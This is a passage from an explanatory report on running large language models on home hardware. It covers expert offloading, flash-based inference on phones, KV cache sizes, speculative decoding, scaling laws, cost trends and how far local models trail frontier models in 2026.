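These are the developers' own tests, and the second machine was a rented server that they restricted to behave like a desktop. Still, the laptop result is impressive, because the model's weights would take up more than twice the card's memory. The GLM-5.2 result shows that a single machine can run an open-weight model far too big for any graphics card, although a machine with that much memory is expensive. With llama.cpp, the same machine generated 7.3 tokens a second. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through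 CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 tokens a second for a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 on a machine with two CPUs and consumer graphics cards.

Long prompts are harder because their thousands of tokens together need almost every expert, so the software has to copy nearly the whole model to the card. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that is about 140 GB, which takes around two seconds on an RTX 5090 system and ten or more on many laptops. Agents send long prompts constantly, so the delays add up, and some agent programs time out after two minutes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds with FreeToken, 232 with llama.cpp and 946 with KTransformers.

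Other programs on the same PC also compete for the CPU. On a machine with a 16 GB RTX 5080, Zhong and colleagues found that KTransformers took 3.6 times as long per token while the PC was compiling software. This is a realistic problem because coding agents compile and test software. Their program, APTO, puts the experts for each layer in a queue, and the graphics card and the CPU take them from opposite ends, so a busy CPU takes fewer. Under CPU load, APTO generated text about three times as fast as KTransformers.

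### Running a model from a phone's storage

Phones have too little memory for this approach. They have plenty of flash storage, which holds apps and photos, but it is much slower than memory. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023) showed how Apple could run a model with only half of its weights in memory and the rest in flash.

"LLM in a flash" used older dense models in which most of the feed-forward block's intermediate values, or neurons, are exactly zero for any given token. The weights attached to those neurons have no effect, so the program doesn't need to load them. A small extra network predicts which neurons will be active, and the program keeps the weights of recently active neurons in memory. It also stores each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights side by side, because flash storage reads data faster in large chunks.

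On an Apple laptop, loading an entire 6.7B model at 16 bits from storage took 2,196 milliseconds per token. Keeping half the model in memory cut this to 1,090 milliseconds. Adding predictions of which neurons would be active reduced it to 738, reusing recently active neurons reduced it to 164, and storing each neuron's weights side by side reduced it to 87. These additional savings rely on many neurons outputting zero, which happens less in many newer models unless a developer modifies and retrains them. Mixtures of experts offer a similar benefit by design because a router selects the weights each token needs.

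In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 35B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max this way. The experts took up 18 GB of storage, but the app used only 1.9 to 2.7 GiB of memory. The model generated about two tokens a second in runs of 512 tokens.

A slightly larger cache for recently used experts made a surprisingly large difference. With a 512 MiB cache, the program never found the expert it needed there, but with 576 MiB the success rate was 39%. Each token uses 320 experts across the model's 40 layers, and the program discarded whichever expert it had used least recently. The smaller cache held 303 experts, so the program always discarded an expert shortly before needing it again. Discarding experts at random raised the success rate at that size to 19%.

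Heat and battery life are further limits. In one series of tests, the phone's temperature status rose from "nominal" to "fair" during the twelfth request of 128 tokens, and Shams stopped the series there. A 512-token run used about 26.5% of the battery per hour, including the screen. A 5,000-token agent task would take over 40 minutes and, at that rate, use about a fifth of the battery. This is a rough estimate from a single recording, but such a large model is not yet practical for everyday use on a phone.

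Apple's phone models are smaller or choose their experts less often. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion weights that Apple trained to work at 2 bits per weight. The weights take up roughly 0.75 GB, or slightly more because one layer uses 4 bits, according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*.

In 2026, Apple added a 20B model that stays in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion weights at a time. Loading new experts for every token would be too slow, so the model picks a set for the whole prompt and changes it only occasionally while it writes. Most of the weights it uses are shared and never change, which reduces loading further. The drawback is that the model can't choose the best experts for each token. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that the model runs on phones with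 12 GB of memory. Apple's announcement doesn't give its bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, the full model would take up 5 GB, and the active part at most 1 GB. Apple also gives no figures for heat or battery use, so it is hard to tell how much better its approach works than Shams's.

### Shrinking the KV cache

A model's weights are only part of what it needs in memory. Its attention blocks look back at earlier tokens through several "heads". For every earlier token, a head uses a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information it contributes. The KV cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token:

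cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 64 layers and 8 key-value heads for Qwen3-32B, whose heads have a size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, where the first 2 is for having both keys and values. A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 8.6 GB.

The weights take up another 18 GB at 4.5 bits each, so the model no longer fits on a 24 GB card. The model also slows down as the cache grows. On an RTX 5090, the maximum speed falls from about 100 tokens a second with a short text to 67 with a full cache.

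Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache. The table applies them to the same 64-layer model and 32,768 tokens:

| Design | Cache size |
|---|---|
| A separate key and value for each of the 64 heads | 68.7 GB |
| Groups of eight heads share keys and values (the actual design) | 8.6 GB |
| Shared heads, with the cache at 8 bits | 4.3 GB plus scales |
| Shared heads, with half the layers limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 4.8 GB |
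| Shared heads, with three-quarters of the layers using linear attention | 2.1 GB plus a fixed amount |
| Latent attention with 576 numbers per token and layer | 2.4 GB |

Sharing heads is now standard. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, instead stores one short list of numbers for each token and layer. The model can compute the keys and values for all its heads from this list. In DeepSeek-V3, the list has 576 numbers, as shown in the table.

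In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, so the layer's cache stops growing once it reaches that length. Other layers still attend to the whole text. Linear-attention layers compress all the preceding text into a summary of fixed size. The summary can lose details, so developers usually combine these layers with ordinary ones. In the Qwen3.6 model that Shams tested, 30 of the 40 layers use linear attention. A similar design probably explains how Hessling's 27B model could handle about 65,000 tokens with only around 3 GB of memory beyond its 19 GB file.

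These summaries, however, cause a problem for agent programs, which often delete old reasoning or tool outputs from the middle of a text. An ordinary cache is still valid up to the point of the change, but a program can't remove part of a summary. It has to go back to an earlier saved copy and reread everything after that point, which Yang and colleagues say can mean thousands of tokens. FreeToken saves copies where agents usually make such changes, such as just before a tool's output.

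Storing the cache in fewer bits is the only one of these options that a user can apply to a finished model. It works like quantizing weights and can also reduce accuracy, especially at very low precision.

### Writing several tokens at once

A model can check several tokens in one pass over its weights, much as it reads a prompt, but normally it writes only one per pass. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then calculates its own probabilities for all those positions at once. The program accepts or rejects the guesses in order:

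1. If the large model gives a guessed token at least as much probability as the draft model did, accept it.
2. Otherwise, accept it with probability p ÷ q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's.
3. At the first rejection, discard the remaining guesses. Choose a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model, in proportion to the difference.

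If the program accepts every guess, it also gets one more token from the large model for free.

The tea example from distillation shows why this doesn't change the large model's output. Let the teacher be the large model and student A the draft model:

| | cup | mug | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, q | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Large model, p | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Guessed and accepted | 60% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
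| Added after a rejection | 27.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Final probability | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |

The draft model guesses "mug" too often, so the program accepts only about a third of those guesses. It rejects 27.9% of all guesses and replaces them with "cup", the only word the draft model guessed too rarely. With any two models, a token's chance of being guessed and accepted is the smaller of p and q, and the replacements add exactly the rest of p. A bad draft model therefore slows the process but doesn't make the answers worse.

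The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the program accepts each one with probability a and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass produces about 3.4 tokens on average. For the 15.2 GB model on an RTX 5090, one pass takes at least 8.5 milliseconds, and four guesses from a 1B draft model add about 1.3 milliseconds. The maximum speed therefore rises from 118 to about 345 tokens a second. Real gains are usually smaller, and guesses are harder to get right in unpredictable text than in text like repetitive code.

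The draft model needs memory too. Some models, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, have a built-in way to predict several tokens, so they don't need a separate draft model. Even so, Tom's Hardware found that some programs couldn't fit this feature into the memory of some of its test machines. Mixtures of experts tend to benefit less from drafting, because the tokens being checked may need different experts, and the chip has to read every expert they need.

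### Why servers get more from each chip

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A company with many users can also use this capacity by processing their requests together. According to Singh and colleagues' figures, an A100 has about 150 times the arithmetic capacity that a single user needs at 16 bits, so it could in principle serve about 150 users in one pass.

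In practice, the users' separate KV caches often become a problem first. Take a 27B model at 16 bits on a B200, with the same cache size per token as Qwen3-32B and 4,096 tokens of text for each user:

| | 1 user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to read | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| KV caches to read | 1.1 GB | 107 GB |
| Minimum time per pass | 7 ms | 21 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 140 | 48 |
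| Total tokens per second | 140 | 4,800 |

Each user gets about a third of the speed, but the chip produces 34 times as much text. This is a large part of why a subscription can cost so much less than a graphics card. With 32,768 tokens each, however, the KV caches of only 14 users would fit in the chip's memory, so a smaller cache saves money in a data centre as well.

Chen and colleagues note that mixtures of experts suit both very large services and single users. A batch of tens of thousands of requests gives every expert plenty of tokens to process, while a single user needs only a few experts at a time. Small batches are less efficient because each additional request may need different experts. In Lv and colleagues' test, increasing the batch from 8 requests to 24 raised the number of experts in use from 13 to 27. A home user who runs several agents at once can therefore gain some efficiency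 from batching, but less than with a dense model.

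## Whether efficiency can replace scale

Compression and efficient software let people run a given model on less hardware. Better training has also made small models far more capable. An 8B model from 2024 does almost as well on academic questions as a 70B model from 2022. But the strongest models have also improved over the same period, so small models can get much better every year without catching up with them.

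### What more training text does for a small model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

L is the loss, and N and D again stand for the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A ÷ Nᵃ is the extra loss from the limited number of weights, and no amount of training removes it. B ÷ Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

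Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were somewhat wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table applies them to two DeepMind models and to a model of the same size as Meta's Llama 3 8B:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
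| Weights | 280B | 70B | 8B |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.173 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 | 2.022 |
| Actual score on academic questions | about 60% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computing power to train, but Gopher had too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on. For a fixed amount of training compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. By the formula, it should be the worst of the three, but it easily beat Gopher, so better data and training methods probably helped as well.

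Meta could have got a lower loss from the same computing power by training a larger model. It makes sense to train a smaller one for longer because training is only part of the cost. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of using the model:

total operations = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as a 27B one trained at 20 tokens per weight. Smaller models can reach the same loss if they train on more text. These are the amounts that the corrected formula gives:

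| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training cost | Cost per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 0.54 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 13.5B | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 9B | 3.5 trillion | 390 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 7B | 8.7 trillion | 1,200 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| 5B | 96 trillion | 19,000 | 33 | 0.19 |
| 4B | no amount is enough | – | – | – |

The 9B model takes over twice as much compute to train as the 27B one, but it makes up the difference after processing about 2.8 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that point in about nine months. Home users have more reason to prefer the 9B model because it needs a third of the memory and they don't pay for the extra training.

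Below about 7B parameters, extra training text quickly becomes less effective at making up for a model's smaller size. To match the 27B model, a 5B model would need more than six times as much text as Llama 3 8B was trained on. A 4B model could never match it, because its small size alone adds more error than limited size and limited text together add to the 27B model.

The figures are rough because few of the training runs used to fit the formula had more than 100 tokens per weight. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per weight, though only their smallest model, with 150 million weights, reached the top of that range. The models kept improving throughout, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. Heavy training can also make a model harder to quantize, which would cancel some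 of the benefit at 4 bits.

However, better methods can change the constants. A 4B model that can't match a 27B one with 2022 methods may well match it with 2026 methods.

### How fast training has become more efficient

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly the methods for building language models improved. It fits a version of the Chinchilla formula, in which each weight and each training token counts for more every year, to the perplexity scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

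Over the same period, developers increased the computing power they used by a factor of about a million. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to this increase and the rest to better methods. They warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain directly, and some methods may help only large models.

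In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain, including other studies' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, was less than 100-fold.

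The study then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from switching to transformers and adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and amount of training text. The estimate is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that came after 2023.

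Gundlach and colleagues use "small scale" to mean a small training budget, not a small number of weights, so their result doesn't show that small models have benefited little from better methods. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 55 times the 2023 budget in their study. A single A100 running at full speed would take 73 years to train it. A model like this can benefit from methods that only help at large training scale and still run on a laptop. The result therefore matters much more for hobbyists who want to train models than for those who want to run them.

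### Ability per weight

For home users, the most relevant measure is how much ability fits into a given number of weights. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call this density:

density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual weights

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The researchers trained a series of small reference models, with up to 0.8 billion weights, and fitted curves that link size to loss and loss to test scores. They applied these curves to 29 open-weight models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion weights from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral's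 7-billion-weight model from the previous September.

There are good reasons to doubt that density will keep growing at that rate, which would let a 2.2B model match today's 27B models in a year and a 175-million-weight model match them in two. The reference models are assumed to have trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text looks denser even if its developer has discovered nothing new. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23B model trained on 1 trillion, so the extra text alone would give it a density of 2.9. Developers can make such increases in training text only a few more times before the returns run out.

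Measured efficiency gains depend even more on the choice of test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports how well 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, answered questions about facts of varying obscurity. If the densing law held for facts, scores at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Density rose on reasoning tests over the same period.

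Small models have become much better at reasoning, but they know about as many facts as older models of the same size. This makes sense if reasoning relies on procedures that a model can learn to store more efficiently, while unrelated facts each take up some space. A home user can partly make up for missing facts by letting the model search the web or a collection of documents, but this helps less when the model doesn't know what to look for.

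Compression doesn't seem to drive the densing trend either. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had lower density than the models they came from. The pruned Minitron and the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 suggest that compression doesn't always lower density, at least when the developer retrains the smaller model well.

### The price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

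Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

Other estimates are much lower. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the listed prices of over 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 52% a year (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write many more tokens. The per-token estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Zhu left out tests whose questions models may have seen in training, the yearly figure changed by 0.49 log points. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost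 of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME competition.

These figures are partly compatible. Epoch tracked the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market, including people who pay for better answers as soon as they become available. Last year's results can now be had for far less, though people who always want the best may pay as much as before.

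None of this shows how many weights a model needs. A service can become cheaper through faster chips, larger batches of users or lower profits, which give home users little or no benefit. Their hardware became more expensive during 2026. An RTX 5090 cost $5,000 in September, enough to pay for 12.5 million science questions at GPT-5.6 Luna's price. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that leading developers are also making a given level of performance cheaper to run, which makes open-weight models less of a threat to them than they might seem.

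### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this competition. Performance depends on how much a developer spends, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how much performance each operation produces. When either of the last two improves, there are two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
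- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach something new.

Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A model that cost $100 million now costs $10 million, which many more companies can afford. But the company that spent $100 million can now spend the same amount on a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so the smaller companies have caught up only with the leader's earlier model.

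In this model, the biggest spenders get any new ability first, including dangerous ones, and it then spreads to others. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance on the task has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is now worth very little. The advantage also shrinks when returns diminish strongly. But a small lead can be very valuable in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, and leaders can extend their advantage by spending more or keeping their methods secret.

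The record since 2023 supports most of this. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best models for a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier, so the access effect has been strong. The leaders have also done more than keep their budgets constant. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. (Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training budgets may not have grown as fast.)

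Almost nobody who runs a model at home trained it. A few well-funded companies trained the models and published the weights. Pilz and colleagues treat this as a separate route from their main example, in which training becomes so cheap that small companies and eventually individuals can train a capable model themselves. Publishing weights spreads access much faster, because home users don't have to wait for training costs to fall by another factor of a thousand. It also makes access depend on those companies' decisions. If they stopped publishing, people could keep the models they already had, but progress at home would slow to the pace that smaller developers could afford.

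### Small models for most work, large ones for the rest

Some researchers think that small models are already good enough for most purposes. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at Nvidia, argues that most of an agent's requests are fairly simple, such as picking a tool, filling in a form or summarising a file, and that sending them all to one huge general model is wasteful. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for difficult cases, such as many-step reasoning, very long texts and judgments that affect safety.

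The data-engineering tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues fit this view quite well, because the 27B model succeeded almost every time. But the 2B model usually failed, so a small model still has to be large enough for the task.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) proposes measuring accuracy per unit of power. Between 2023 and 2025, this ratio improved 5.3-fold for local models because both models and chips got better, although data-centre chips were still about 1.5 times as efficient. The measure suits questions where a wrong answer does little harm, but it can be misleading for tasks such as checking a contract, where most people would accept higher power use for fewer mistakes. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and uses 20 watts scores over four times as high as one that is right 90% of the time and uses 100 watts, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

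The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess programs, for example, overtook human champions mainly by searching huge numbers of possible moves. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly calls computing power the key to AI progress and treats methods and data as important but secondary.

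Sutton's lesson is about computing power, not the number of weights. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens took enormous computing power to produce, so its success hardly counts against the lesson. Matching frontier models with little training compute would count against it, but the evidence on efficiency doesn't suggest that anyone is close to doing this.

The largest models of 2026 also fit his view. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models at the end of the year, come from companies that spend billions on computing. Those companies also have more researchers and better data, and outsiders can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of computing, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

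The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Most requests are easy, and a small model will probably be good enough for any fixed task eventually. But people keep finding harder tasks, and these can account for much of the value and danger even if they are a small share of requests. Efficiency can replace scale for work that frontier models could already do a year or two ago, but it mostly hasn't for abilities that have only just appeared.

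### Buying ability with more tokens

Reasoning models complicate this, because they can improve their answers by writing more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training would, though each answer takes more computation.

Generating more text initially seems to favour small models. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so an 8B model can write 10,000 tokens with as many operations as an 80B model needs for 1,000. It can also try a problem many times. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, 59 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. A larger model that succeeds in 20% of attempts needs only 14, but the small model may still use less computation overall.

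Repeated attempts don't help when a model has almost no chance of success, or when nobody can tell which answer is right. Attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller than calculated.

The bigger problem for home users is that data centres can generate far more tokens. Suppose a task needs 100 agents that write 5,000 tokens each. An RTX 5090 running a 27B model for one agent at a time, at 80 tokens a second, would take an hour and three-quarters. One B200 serving all 100 at once could in theory finish in under two minutes, and a large developer has many thousands of these chips. The home card can also run several agents at once, but their KV caches soon fill its memory.

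More efficient models don't close the gap between home computers and data centres, because data centres can run them too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch's upper-bound estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents, assuming they run on cheap models. A better small model lets a home user run one or a few better agents, but it lets a company run thousands.

Pilz and colleagues expected that this advantage could help with defence. Even if a company's best model were no more capable than one anyone could download, the company could run many more copies, for example to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. They were less hopeful about biology, where a somewhat weaker model might help someone design a toxic agent that even a very capable model could not easily find a cure for.

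## How far local models trail the frontier

On standard tests, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card score about as well as the frontier (the strongest publicly available models) did six months to a year earlier. The best open-weight models of any size are only three or four months behind, but they are far too big for home hardware. In everyday use, local models are probably further behind, because small models are weakest at things that standard tests measure badly, such as long tasks and obscure facts.

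### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

In the most careful measurement, from August 2025, Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time. It assumed 4-bit files, which average 0.54 bytes per weight, and set aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) This gave limits of roughly 28B parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40B for the RTX 5090.

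Epoch then collected scores for the strongest open-weight models below each limit. It preferred independent results, because developers' own figures tend to be slightly higher. It fitted one straight line to these models' best scores over time and another to the scores of frontier models, then averaged the distance between the lines in months:

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
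| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. At the time, it included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so its similar lag partly reflects the lags on those two benchmarks.

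Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Such tuning could explain the LMArena result, because users there ask their own questions, though voters may also just prefer the style of large models. The 12.4-month lag is an average over about two years, over which home-sized models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. At the end of July 2025 Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 1,382, compared with 1,398 for OpenAI's o1, which was released less than eight months earlier.

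The allowance of 8,000 tokens now looks too small. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to 15 GiB. An RTX 5090 would then have about 12.8 GiB left for weights, enough for a 25B model instead of a 40B one. Designs with smaller caches have since offset some of this increase in memory use.

### An estimate for late 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, included no update of the study by November 2026, but published scores allow a rough estimate. For each home-sized model in the table, the lag is the time between that model and a frontier model that had already scored higher. An even earlier frontier model may also have scored higher, so each figure is a minimum.

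| Home-sized model | Score | Earlier frontier model | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, February 2026 | 144.9 | o3, April 2025: 147.3 | 10 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B, April 2026 | 46 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 48 | 5 months |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, August 2026 | 52 | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 55 | 4 months |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B, November 2026 | 306 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: at least 323 | 5 months |

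The scores are on four different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. The Qwen 3.5 and o3 scores come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rest come from Artificial Analysis. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists the Qwen3.6 score, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* lists the Gemini 3 Pro score.

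The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to Qwen 3.8's result in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-5.5's score of 55, from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, is on a slightly older version of the same index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the revision moved most scores by less than a point. The figure of 306 for Nanbeige4.3-33B, a model from a little-known Chinese developer, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The date for Claude Fable 5 follows from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

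Single comparisons like these are very uncertain. Epoch's score for Qwen 3.5 ranges from 141.0 to 151.4 within its margin of error. The frontier passed 141.0 more than a year before Qwen 3.5 came out, and 151.4 about three months before.

The lags were also longer by early December, because the frontier had advanced while home-sized models had hardly improved since August. By then, more than seven months had passed since GPT-5.5 beat Qwen 3.8 27B's score. Nanbeige's model is only three points ahead of Qwen's, and the frontier is at 368. Epoch's range of six to twelve months therefore still seems about right.

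### Open-weight models of any size

The much shorter lag that people often quote is for models that need a data centre. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the most capable open-weight and closed models since January 2026 and found an average gap of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the gap at three months.

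Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which estimates test difficulty and model ability together so that scores stay comparable when the tests change. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

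Some arithmetic shows why these aren't home models. GLM-5.2, which was the top open-weight model in mid-2026, has 753 billion weights:

753 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 424 GB

That is the memory of fourteen RTX 5090s. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights and would take up 619 GB. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion (Willison, 2026) and would take up 1,575 GB. Heavier compression doesn't help enough. The smallest available version of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights, is 233 GB (Bartlett, 2026, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*). Even at less than 2 bits per weight, it would need eight RTX 5090s.

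The frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368 on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights, scores 31 points lower, and Nanbeige4.3-33B, which fits on home hardware, scores another 31 points below Kimi. Restricting yourself to open weights therefore lowers the score by about as much as further restricting yourself to models that fit at home.

### Why the lag depends on how you measure it

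The lag depends heavily on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though neither it nor the model it had matched changed in between. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so quoting it only on release days makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

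The lag also varies between releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb plots each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones and finds lags from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The longest was for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released a month later, 130 days behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful, such as training them to reason or to work as agents, and pulls ahead. Others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper therefore measures each era with the tests of its time, and finds that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. There have been only three eras, so this is thin evidence for a trend.

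The measured lag depends on the test. Open-weight models trail by about four months on Epoch's general index, six to seven months on cybersecurity, and about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for furniture assembly, so that result may better reflect the lag on unfamiliar tasks. It could also just mean that open-weight models are worse with images.

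All these lags are between public releases. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are further behind what the leading developers can use themselves.

### What fits on each device

The table shows some of the best models for each kind of device in late 2026, with Progress Index scores from Artificial Analysis. The phone models come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. File sizes assume 4.5 bits per weight and leave out the KV cache.

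| Device | Model | Size at 4.5 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | LFM3-1.7B | 1.0 GB | 216 |
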